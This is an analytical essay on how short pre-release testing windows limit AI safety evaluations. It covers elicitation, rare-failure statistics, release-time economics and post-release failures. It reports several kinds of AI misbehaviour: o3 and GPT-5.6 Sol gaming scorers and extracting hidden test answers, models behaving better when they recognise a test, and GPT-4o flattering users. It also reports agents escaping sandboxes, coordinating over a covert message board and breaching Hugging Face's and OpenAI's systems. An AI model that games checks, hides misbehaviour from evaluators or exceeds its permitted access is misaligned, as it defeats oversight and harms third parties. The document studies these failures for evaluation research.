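| Speeding up AI software | Experimental scaffold instead of the standard one | More than twice the performance |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex | OpenAI's own scaffold instead of a general one | 57.5% rose to 64.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Prompt asking for more thorough work | 80.8% rose to 81.4% |
| MCP-Atlas | Maximum instead of high reasoning effort | 62.7% fell to 59.5% |

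A tester with three days has to guess which of these changes to try. Most would have made little difference, and the last made the model look worse, but leaving out the first would have halved the measured ability.

That result mattered for Anthropic's own assessment. One of its thresholds is the ability to fully automate the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. None of the 16 employees it surveyed believed Opus 4.6 could do this with current or near-future scaffolds, but some thought it already could with a sufficiently powerful one. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but because it was unsure, it prepared the sabotage risk report that its policy requires once a model crosses it. This is a sensible way to handle a missing upper bound if the extra precautions are strong enough.

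Tests with human participants can understate a model for the same reason. Anthropic had experts with PhDs write instructions for reconstructing a virus that is difficult to make. Their scores follow the time they had:

| Model the experts used | Time allowed | Average score | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 0.50 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 0.52 | 6.6 |
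| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 0.61 | 5.6 |

Anthropic acknowledges that the different time limits may explain some of the differences in results, so its finding that Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5 is weak. The more important conclusion, that Opus 4.6 did not meet Anthropic's threshold of fewer than 1.8 critical failures, looks more reliable, because one more day would probably not have removed almost five failures. However, someone trying to make a weapon could work for longer than the three or four days allowed in the test.

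METR's evaluation of o3 left reasons for caution even after about three weeks of testing. METR estimated that o3 had a "time horizon" of about an hour and a half, meaning that it could complete tasks that take a skilled person that long about half the time. This was longer than for any other public model at the time. METR did not think o3 posed significant catastrophic risks. However, OpenAI's summary of the work says that testing a finished model supports only limited assurances, and that evaluators may need to account for known gaps in elicitation, among other things.

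METR concluded that testing a model's abilities before release is "not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself", as quoted in The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI*.

### How to score a model that cheats

METR also caught o3 cheating in roughly 1% of its attempts. In one task, the model had to make software run faster. In 5 of 24 runs, it tampered with the scoring instead, for example by changing the timer to record an implausibly short time. METR counted successful cheating as failure, which made little difference to the overall results while cheating was rare.

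With GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, cheating decided the result. METR detected more of it than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In some tasks, the model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests, and in another it found hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways:

| How METR scored the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
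|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same attempts. Scoring an attempt in which the model cheated as either a failure or a success requires assuming whether the model could have solved the task honestly. Excluding these attempts avoids that assumption, but METR then had no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, so the interval became very wide.

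METR does not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. Running the same tasks for another month would have narrowed the interval around each estimate without showing which way of scoring was right. METR could have made better use of extra time by closing the loopholes or rewording the instructions, since it believes the wording affects how often a model cheats. It would also have needed longer tasks, which are slow to build. Timing a skilled person on a 270-hour task takes nearly seven 40-hour weeks.

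METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of other leading models, and that the model could not fully automate AI research. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores. The judgement may well be correct, but those scores came from OpenAI, the model's developer.

Time pressure can also make testers rely on the model they are testing. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 extensively to repair the software that tested it, analyse the results and fix problems "under time pressure". It acknowledges that a model with hidden goals could use such work to distort its own assessment. Anthropic found no sign of such goals in Opus 4.6 and did not consider the risk significant, but it warns that hurried staff may accept code changes they do not fully understand.

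### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness can make a test unreliable even if the model does not cheat. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its good behaviour during testing is weak evidence of how it will behave with real users.

The external tests of Claude Opus 4.6 led to very different conclusions on this point. The UK institute checked whether the model would sabotage AI safety research by giving it simulated work as a research assistant inside an AI company. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of this method on four models. The institute had three working days to test Opus 4.6 and found no sabotage. It could presumably reach this finding in that time because it already had its scenarios and could compare the results with those for two earlier models.

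The institute also measured whether the models could tell its simulations from real use:

| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned a test without prompting | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Picked out the test from a pair of conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognised a single conversation as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Guessing would give 50% on the middle measure. Opus 4.6 was the best of the three at recognising tests but mentioned them least often. A tester who counted only those mentions would have concluded that evaluation awareness had fallen. The institute warned that a model might sabotage research extremely rarely, or only when it was confident nobody would catch it.

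Apollo tested an early checkpoint of Opus 4.6 and saw the model mention tests often. It found no extreme misbehaviour, but decided that it could learn little about the model's safety without substantial further experiments, which would have taken significant time. It therefore gave no formal assessment and said that its work should not count as evidence for or against the model. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 anyway and published Apollo's statement in the system card.

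The short window mattered because more time would have let Apollo build those experiments, although repeating the existing tests for longer would have achieved almost nothing. thezvi criticised Anthropic for giving outside testers only days, but thought he would probably have supported releasing the model after proper testing.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real situations of a certain kind, never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and recognises four out of five tests. Testers will see it misbehave in 0.4% of their runs. If they do 1,000 runs, they will find about 4 cases, and if they do 100,000, about 400. The larger test measures the 0.4% more precisely, but the true rate is still five times as high. If the testers instead spend their time making the scenarios more realistic, so that the model recognises only one in five, the measured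 rate rises to 1.6%.

Another approach is to change the model. Anthropic's researchers located patterns inside Opus 4.6 that represent the idea of being tested, suppressed them, and ran some of the tests again. They concluded that the model's awareness of being tested may modestly reduce its bad behaviour in tests, especially its willingness to follow harmful instructions. They believe a much less aware Opus 4.6 would behave only slightly worse than their main tests suggested. This is some of the best evidence on the question, but it depends on whether the suppression removed most of the model's awareness.

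### What deeper access would add

Most external evaluators could not repeat that experiment however much time they had, because they can only send the model questions and read its answers, which Charnock and colleagues call black-box access. With grey-box access, evaluators can also see some of the model's internal signals or train it further on their own data. With white-box access, they can examine and alter the model's internal workings. Charnock and colleagues think black-box access may be enough for a minor update, while a model with a large jump in ability may need white-box access.

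With deeper access, an evaluator could leak the developer's trade secrets or details of the safeguards, and in the worst case someone could reconstruct part of the model. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators could work on the developer's premises, or through a connection that keeps the model on the developer's servers. These arrangements take staff time to set up, so a developer that first considers them a week before launch will probably decide against them.

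Information about a model can also help outside testers. An automated review of GPT-5's written reasoning helped METR judge that the model was probably not hiding its abilities on purpose. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about how it had trained and tested the model. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. That confidence depends on OpenAI having answered truthfully.

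METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was easy to see, because OpenAI's monitoring would then probably catch worse behaviour too. If a later model showed much less cheating, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to hide it. METR says testers cannot tell from an ordinary evaluation before release whether such a model cheats less or hides it better, because finding out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

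Some evaluators would rather start earlier than get a longer window at the end. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during testing, Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo, argued that a dangerous model could already do harm during training or internal tests. The Future of Life Institute found that the external safety tests of GPT-5 finished only after OpenAI's own staff were widely using the model. Giving those evaluators four more weeks before the public launch would not have protected anyone from what the model did inside the company.

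## How many failures a shorter test misses

A realistic, well-designed test can still miss a failure because the failure is rare. Shortening the test makes a miss more likely, but how much more depends on how often the failure occurs, and for some failures it makes almost no difference.

### Finding a rare failure

If a failure occurs with probability p in each conversation, the chance that it appears at least once in n independent test conversations is 1 − (1 − p)^n, because (1 − p)^n is the chance that it appears in none of them.

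If a failure occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations has a 9.5% chance of finding it. Testers need about 300,000 conversations for a 95% chance. If the released model handles 100 million conversations a day, the failure occurs about 1,000 times a day.

The next table compares a four-week test with a one-week test, assuming that testers run 10,000 conversations a week:

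| How often the failure occurs | Chance of finding it in four weeks | Chance of finding it in one week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 conversations | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 98% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3.9% | 1.0% |

The shorter test still finds the common failures, and the longer one would probably have missed the rarest anyway. The chance of finding a failure drops most, from 84% to 37%, when it occurs about once in 22,000 conversations. The shorter test can also miss many more failures in total when a model has many rare ones. If a model had 100 different failures that each occurred once in 100,000 conversations, testers would find about 33 of them in four weeks and 9 or 10 in one week.

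A short test with no failures also supports a weaker conclusion than a longer one. If testers see no failures in n conversations, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three and derive it by solving (1 − p)^n = 5% for the failure rate p. After 10,000 clean conversations, the rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, or 30,000 failures a day at 100 million conversations a day. After 300,000 clean conversations, the limit falls to 1,000 failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, because the rule gives only the highest rate that the test has not ruled out.

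With enough computing power, running 300,000 short conversations doesn't have to take weeks. Long tasks are harder to run at that scale, since 300,000 runs at $10 each cost $3 million. People also have to check the results, and if the grading software wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000, they have to read about 300 false alarms to find about 3 real failures. A tight schedule may therefore reduce the checking more than it reduces the number of runs.

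Testers can also improve their chances of finding a failure by choosing which subjects to test. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 ordinary conversations might occur once in 100 conversations about the subject that triggers it, and 300 of those would give testers a 95% chance of finding it. But they first have to suspect that subject, so an extra week spent working out which subjects to test can help more than a much larger number of routine tests.

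### Forecasting failures that did not occur in the test

Testers can learn something about a failure without seeing it. A model that refuses a dangerous request might comply once in 10,000 attempts, or almost never, and one refusal looks the same in both cases. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, use these differences in the probability of compliance to predict what will happen when far more people use the model.

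Jones and colleagues begin by measuring each query's "elicitation probability", which is the share of the model's answers that show the unwanted behaviour when the query is repeated many times. Most of the danger comes from the few worst queries, and a larger group of users will send worse ones. They therefore rank the queries by this probability and look at how quickly it rises towards the top.

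Suppose testers try 1,000 queries. The tenth worst gets a harmful answer once in 100 million attempts, and the worst gets one once in 10,000. As queries become ten times rarer, the number of zeros in these figures halves, from eight to four. If this pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 queries will get a harmful answer once in 100 attempts, and the worst of 100,000 will get one once in ten. The testers may never have seen a harmful answer, but they can expect the first 100,000 queries after release to include one that gets a harmful answer a tenth of the time.

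Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores. They chose this form because of extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. In one of the theory's standard patterns, the highest scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries.

They tested this on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. For each substance, they generated 100,000 queries, used 100 to 1,000 of them to make a forecast, and compared it with the results from a separate set of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, the forecast was that close 86% of the time.

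A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they falsely reassure the developer. Even with the new method, the average error was equivalent to a factor of about 50, so a minority of forecasts must have been very far off.

Jones and colleagues also found that the total risk can be high even when no single query works reliably. If an attacker sends 10,000 different queries and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%.

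In another experiment, the same researchers gave a model 100,000 different sets of standing instructions, such as to act as a health assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. In cases where no instructions in the test had made the model prefer the harmful answer, the forecast of that answer's highest probability was off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method. This is weaker support, because the advantage is small and a model's answers to invented multiple-choice questions may not match what it does in real work.

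The method's greatest weakness is its assumption that users will send the same kinds of queries as the testers. Attackers adapt to the model they face, and customers find new uses for it. Jones and colleagues also tested forecasts only up to about 1,000 times the initial number of queries. Forecasting from 1,000 queries to 100 million would mean extrapolating to 100,000 times the initial number.

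The method also takes more work than it appears to. Most of the experiments measured the chance that a model would produce one specific harmful sentence, which takes a single calculation if the tester can see the model's internal probabilities. A tester who can only read the answers has to sample them repeatedly, so 1,000 queries with 100 answers each would mean grading 100,000 answers. Still, a developer that already knows which failure it is looking for could learn much more from a short test this way.

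### When a firm would stop testing

A firm that wants to keep its own costs down will stop testing before it has found every failure. How soon it stops depends on how much it loses by waiting and what share of the damage from a failure it has to pay for.

Amrit Goel and Kazu Okumoto published a simple model of software testing in 1979 that engineers still use. In their model, the expected number of failures that testers find by day T is a(1 − e^(−bT)), where a is the total number of failures in the product and b is roughly the share of the remaining failures that testers find each day. *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013) lists the model's assumptions: testers find failures at a rate proportional to the number left, every failure is equally easy to find, and engineers repair each one instantly and perfectly.

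Let k be the cost of each day of delay, and d the extra cost to the firm of a failure that someone finds after release instead of during testing. Assume that users eventually find everything the testers missed. One more day of testing then costs k and saves about abd × e^(−bT), the number of failures found that day multiplied by what each one saves. The firm does best to stop when the two are equal, which gives the release date:

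T* = (1/b) ln(abd/k)

If abd is no more than k, even the first day of testing costs more than it saves, and T* is zero. According to *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (2009), Goel and Okumoto likewise concluded that very high costs of testing or delay favour no testing, and that a very high cost of repair after release, relative to the system's usefulness, favours not using the system.

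The numbers in the next table are illustrative and do not describe any developer. They are calculated for a model with 100 failures (a = 100), where testers find about 5% of the remaining failures each day (b = 0.05).

| Cost of a day's delay (k) | Extra cost to the firm of a late failure (d) | Days of testing | Failures left at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $2 million | 46 | 10 |
| $1 million | $1 million | 32 | 20 |
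| $5 million | $2 million | 14 | 50 |
| $5 million | $1 million | 0 | 100 |

In the first row, testers find about five failures on the first day, which saves the firm nearly $10 million. By day 46 they find one every two days, which saves $1 million a day, just enough to cover the cost of delay. When delay costs $5 million a day, they reach this break-even point on day 14. If the firm also bears only half the damage from a late failure, because users or others bear the rest, it does not test at all.

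In this example, doubling the cost of delay or halving what the firm pays for a late failure always shortens the test by 14 days. That cuts a 46-day test by less than a third but eliminates a 14-day test. A developer that has already cut its testing to two weeks may therefore have no reason of its own to test at all if the pressure doubles again.

The number of failures left at release is k/(bd), which does not depend on how many there were at the start. If the model had started with 200 failures instead of 100, the firm would test for 14 days longer and release it with the same number left. A long test can therefore be a sign of a careful developer or of a model that started with more failures.

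If better tools speed up testing and double b in the first row, the best test length falls from 46 days to 30, and the test misses 5 failures instead of 10. OpenAI's argument that automation justified shorter tests could therefore be right for the failures that automated tests can find.

The firm's best release date may be much too early for everyone else. Suppose $4 million of the $5 million daily cost of delay is profit that a rival would earn instead, so society loses only $1 million a day. The best test for society then lasts 46 days and costs $66 million, of which $46 million comes from delay and $20 million from late failures. A firm that pays for only half the damage would release at once, and the 100 failures would cost society $200 million.

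Even the careful firm in the first row should expect failures soon after release. *Optimal Release Time Decision from Fuzzy Mathematical Programming Perspective* (2015) calculates the chance of no failures in a given period as e^(−m), where m is the expected number of failures in that period. With 10 failures left, that chance is 61% for the first day but less than 0.1% for the first month. These figures assume that users find failures no faster than testers did, but millions of users would probably find them much faster.

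In an earlier example, delaying a model by four weeks would cost Anthropic about $420 million, or $15 million a day. With the same a and b, a firm facing that daily cost would test only if the average late failure cost it more than $3 million extra. This estimate is far too rough to predict what Anthropic would do, especially because several of the assumptions behind it fit AI badly.

### Which assumptions fail for AI models

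Nobody knows how many failures an AI model has, and early test results are a poor guide to the number. Suppose one model has 100 failures, and testers find 5% of the remaining ones each day. Another has 500 that are harder to find, and testers find 1% of the remaining ones each day. After a week, testers would expect to have found about 30 failures in the first model and 34 in the second. Chance could easily produce a difference that small, but the first model would have about 70 failures left and the second 466. Only a longer test would distinguish the models. By day 46, testers would expect to have found about 90 failures in the first and 185 in the second.

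Repair is also less reliable than the formula assumes. Ordinary software can often be fixed by changing a few lines of code, but developers often fix an AI model by training it further, which can change its behaviour elsewhere. If repairs create new failures, the total number of failures keeps changing during the test.

Testers rarely find failures at such a regular pace either. *Improving the Testability of Object-oriented Software during Testing and Debugging Processes* (2013) describes models in which discovery starts slowly, either because testers get better with practice or because some faults stay hidden until engineers remove others. In one standard model of this kind, testers who find 90 of 100 failures by day 46 would have found only 12 after a week, compared with 30 in the original model. AI evaluators who spend their first days connecting the model and improving their tools probably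 face a similar slow start, so a very short test would find even fewer failures than the original model predicts.

Later in the test, the opposite problem appears, because the common failures have already turned up and the rest take longer and longer to find. *The Use of Cuckoo Search in Estimating the Parameters of Software Reliability* (2013) includes an alternative curve that engineers developed for hardware. It has no upper limit on the number of failures, which may fit AI better, because customers keep finding new uses for a model and new ways for it to go wrong. On a typical curve of this kind, testers have to work four times as long to find twice as many failures.

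AI tests are often similar, so a large number of them is less informative than it looks. A test of 10,000 conversations might consist of 100 scenarios, each with 100 slightly different wordings. If the scenario alone determines whether the model fails, the testers have in effect run only 100 tests. By the rule of three, a clean result would rule out only failure rates above 3%, instead of those above 0.03%.

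The most serious problem is that one failure can do more damage than all the others together. Suppose a = 100, b = 0.05 and each day of delay costs the firm $5 million. If 99 failures would cost $1 million each and one would cost $10 billion, the average failure costs about $101 million and the best test lasts 92 days. Without the severe failure, the first day of testing would save only $4.95 million, less than the cost of the delay, so the firm would not test at all. The best release date therefore changes by three months depending on whether the severe failure exists, which is partly what the firm would be testing to find out.

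For these reasons, an AI developer cannot use the formula to work out how many days to test. Its more general prediction, that people check less and so miss more errors when they have more to lose by delaying, may still be right. There is little data to test it on AI developers, since most do not publish how long they test. Researchers have studied something similar in other fields, where they can compare hurried work with slower work.

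### Drugs approved just before a deadline

The closest parallel is the approval of new medicines. In 1992, the US Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) money from drug companies' fees in return for faster reviews. The agency had six months to review the most important new drugs and 12 months, later 10, to review the rest. It had to meet these deadlines for nine out of ten drugs or risk losing tens of millions of dollars.

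Daniel Carpenter of Harvard and his colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that drugs approved just before the FDA's deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA replied that the data contained mistakes. According to CTV News, its drug chief, Janet Woodcock, said, "FDA won't approve a drug if we are not ready," and pointed out that the agency could always refuse approval.

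Carpenter acknowledged mistakes but said the finding held after he corrected them and added newer data, according to Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds*. Of 88 drugs approved on deadline, 15% (about 13) later received a severe warning or left the market, compared with 5% (about 11) of 226 others. With counts this small, reclassifying a few drugs could change the result considerably.

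In a later, larger study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues first checked whether the deadlines changed when the FDA made its decisions. Data on 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 showed that they did. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the approval rate had fallen nearly twelvefold. Before the deadlines existed, approvals did not peak in the sixth month.

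Carpenter and colleagues then compared what happened to 337 of the drugs after approval. Those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of later receiving a "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label, and 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. The probabilities differ by slightly less than the odds. For example, multiplying the odds by 3.27 raises a 5% chance of a new warning to about 15%.

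The deadline may not have caused these problems. A drug with unclear risks takes longer to review, so it is more likely both to reach the deadline and to cause trouble afterwards. Carpenter and colleagues tried to account for this by adjusting for the disease the drug treats, how many other drugs treat it, the drug's priority and the company's experience. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argue in *Time Enough for Safety* that the study left out obvious alternative explanations and contained several clear data errors, and that with clean data the link was neither robust nor statistically significant.

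Later work avoids part of this objection by using dates unrelated to when a company applied. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that approvals around the world surge in December, at the end of each month and before major national holidays. Drugs approved then had significantly more adverse effects, including hospitalisations and deaths, and the link was strongest for the most rushed approvals. A difficult drug has no particular reason to come up for decision just before a holiday, but officials may choose which drugs to finish before they leave, so this evidence isn't conclusive either.

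The drug studies give stronger evidence that deadlines bunch decisions together than that they harm patients. They also cover only part of what AI developers do, because the FDA reviews trials that drug companies have already run. A deadline shortens the time officials have to consider the results, not the trials themselves. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the damage occurs late in the process, when officials discuss a drug's warnings and how to manage its risks. The nearest equivalent for an AI developer is the last week before release, when staff interpret the test results and decide on safeguards. If the comparison holds, it is worth keeping that week for this work even when the tests are complete.

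### Scientists racing to publish

Competition can also lower quality even without an official deadline. In structural biology, researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and put them in a public database, the Protein Data Bank. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit, so a team that keeps improving its work risks losing that credit to another.

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, use this database because it records each structure's quality with standard measures, such as how closely the proposed shape matches the experimental data. They can also see how many teams are working on the same protein, because scientists report when they take a sample to a synchrotron, a machine whose intense X-rays reveal a protein's structure (Clancy, in the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*).

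Hill and Stein found that the proteins with the greatest scientific potential attracted more competition, and that teams finished those structures sooner and at lower quality. The lower quality probably wasn't just because important proteins are harder to study, since one would expect harder proteins to take longer. The pattern was also weaker among scientists whose jobs made them care less about publishing first, which suggests that the race to publish was at least partly responsible.

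Hill and Stein estimate that improving the low-quality structures has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the database began in 1971. Even the lower figure is a lot to spend on improving work that the first team could have done better.

The penalty for coming second in science is fairly modest. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) found that teams beaten to publication received 21% fewer citations and were less likely to appear in the top journals. If a loss of that size is enough to make scientists hurry, a lead of a few weeks could be enough to make AI developers hurry too, even though the next model may soon reverse it.

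Two differences make the comparison uncertain. A poor protein structure mostly wastes other scientists' time, and they can replace it with a better one. An AI developer may have to pay for some of the harm its model does, which gives it a reason for caution that the scientists lack. But poor testing is harder to detect than a poor protein structure, because anyone can look up the structure's quality.

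### Selling software first and patching it later

Releasing a product with known faults can be the right decision. A software company writes a patch once and can copy it to every customer for almost nothing. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) presents an economic model of a company that chooses when to release its product and how much to spend on patching it afterwards.

The version of *Sell First, Fix Later* published in 2006 concludes that a larger market makes it worthwhile to release software earlier, with more bugs, and fix them later. An earlier release earns more when there are more customers, but the cost of writing a patch stays the same. Physical goods are different because the manufacturer has to repair or replace each one.

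Arora and colleagues also find that a monopolist releases its software with fewer bugs but later than would be best for society, because it takes too little account of how much customers would benefit from having the product sooner. So more testing is not always better, and some pressure to release earlier can help the public.

Their 2003 version adds a competitor. The firm that offers customers more value always enters the market earlier than a monopolist would. Its product has more bugs at first, but it invests more in patches, so its customers get better support. This agrees with the prediction that competition shortens testing, although here customers can end up better off. The result is theoretical and shows only that this can happen under the model's assumptions.

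Patching works less well if customers do not install the patch. August, Dao and Kim give the example of WannaCry, malicious software that locked people's files and demanded payment. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017 for the weakness WannaCry used. Two months later, WannaCry struck more than 200,000 unpatched computers in over 150 countries.

AI developers that run their models on their own servers mostly avoid this delay, since they can change the model for every customer at once. According to *Patching the Cloud*, a company that runs software for its customers also bears more of the cost of defects than one whose customers run it themselves. This encourages more testing, although easy patching has the opposite effect. Developers that let people download their models are in a much worse position than Microsoft was, because they cannot force anyone to replace the old version, and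 people who want to misuse it have good reason to keep it.

The case for releasing first and patching later is strongest for failures that users notice quickly, that cause little harm and that engineers can repair. Badly formatted tables in a chatbot's answers meet all three conditions. If a failure occurs 1,000 times a day and a developer takes three days to notice and repair it, about 3,000 people encounter it before the repair. That may be acceptable if each of them loses a minute. It is much harder to justify if the model gives even one of them working instructions for a weapon, because changing the model afterwards does not take back the answer.

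## Failures that came to light too late

Longer testing would have caught some of the failures that appear after a model is already in use, but not others. Four questions help to tell them apart. Could testers have found the failure with methods they already knew? Had the developer planned a test for it? Would more days of testing have found it? Did anyone raise it before the developer decided to release the model?

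| Cause | Answers that point to it | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of time | The developer had planned a suitable test, and more days of it would have found the failure | A longer test |
| Missing test | Known methods could have found the failure, but nobody planned to use them | A new test |
| Poor monitoring | The failure was already happening on the developer's own computers, but nobody was watching closely enough | Better monitoring, and staff who act on its alerts |
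| Warning overruled | Someone raised the problem, and the developer went ahead anyway | A rule on which warnings stop a test or a release |

A failure can have several of these causes at once. Haste can lead to any of them, for example when a team has no time to build a test it knows it needs. If no known method could have found the failure, the developer could have learned of it only from new research or from people using the model.

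Hindsight makes the answers look clearer than they were, because a vague warning seems obvious to someone who knows what happened next. In the two cases with the fullest public record, much of the evidence also comes from OpenAI, the developer.

### The update that made ChatGPT too agreeable

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model that most people then used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a case, reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them.

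A week after the release, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained the decision. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One was a new reward signal, a score that steers training towards some answers and away from others, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, and OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

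OpenAI had tested the combined model in several ways before releasing it:

| Test | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Presumably passed, since a failure could block the release |
| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down, preferences between two answers, patterns of use | Users seemed to like the model |
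| Conversations with expert testers | Whether the model felt helpful and respectful | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off |

None of the tests required before the model's release tracked sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while. The company was also researching related problems, such as people's emotional reliance on a model, but had not turned that research into tests for new releases. The expert testers did not name sycophancy either, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style.

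OpenAI therefore had good numbers but also a vague unease about the update. It released the update because the trial users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The company watched early use for two days and could see by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the instructions ChatGPT receives before every conversation, which removed much of the problem. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, and this took about 24 hours. People had the faulty model, uncorrected or partly corrected, for up to five days.

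Running the same user trial for longer would probably not have helped. Suppose 55% of users preferred the new version. With 1,000 comparisons, OpenAI would know that figure to within about 3 percentage points, and with 100,000, to within about 0.3. The extra data would only have made the company more confident that users liked the model, and their liking it was part of the problem. A longer trial with a different measure might have worked, such as asking users a month later whether they regretted following the model's advice.

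A few days spent investigating the expert testers' unease would have been more useful. Using existing methods, they could have asked the model the same question twice, once as a supporter of an idea and once as an opponent, and checked whether it praised both. The problem therefore seems to be mainly that this test was missing, made worse because OpenAI gave a weak warning less weight than its numbers. OpenAI's account mentions no deadline or rival, but a company has little reason to volunteer such details. Hurry may have played a part, though there is no evidence that it did.

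OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and promising to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release. Until then, it had used its tests for deception and hallucination (confidently stating falsehoods) mostly to track progress. It said it would now hold back a model if experts judged that it should, even when the user trial looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early and to publish the known limitations of small updates. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle. Any scheme that tests a model more lightly when it resembles the last one can miss this kind of failure, because an update can leave a model's abilities almost unchanged and still make it behave much worse.

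### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents (models that use tools to work through long tasks), they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit security weaknesses. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, computing environments meant to be cut off from the internet, and switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. A research model that OpenAI did not intend to release carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

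The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into part of OpenAI's network and could read 956 secrets stored there. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

The attack did not come without warning. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on 26 August, gives these dates:

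| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 4–6 July | Agents overloaded an internal service until it failed, and responders found that someone or something had taken control of it and repaired it |
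| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an attack |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to its own agents, and it stopped the test |
| 21 July | OpenAI said publicly that its models were responsible |

The attack came more than six weeks after the first sighting and two weeks after the alert of 27 June. OpenAI's responders had worked out by the day of the alert that agents were using a message board to move around the network. But the leaders who dealt with the outage a week later, and who could have kept the tests switched off, either did not know about the board or did not see why it mattered.

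OpenAI also treated the events as a security problem. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, it says it first saw even the attack mainly that way, and only later as models resorting to forbidden strategies to solve hard tasks. After the outage, staff closed the routes the agents had used and restarted the tests two days after opening an investigation. They had not addressed why the agents were looking for a way out, and within a day some agents had found another.

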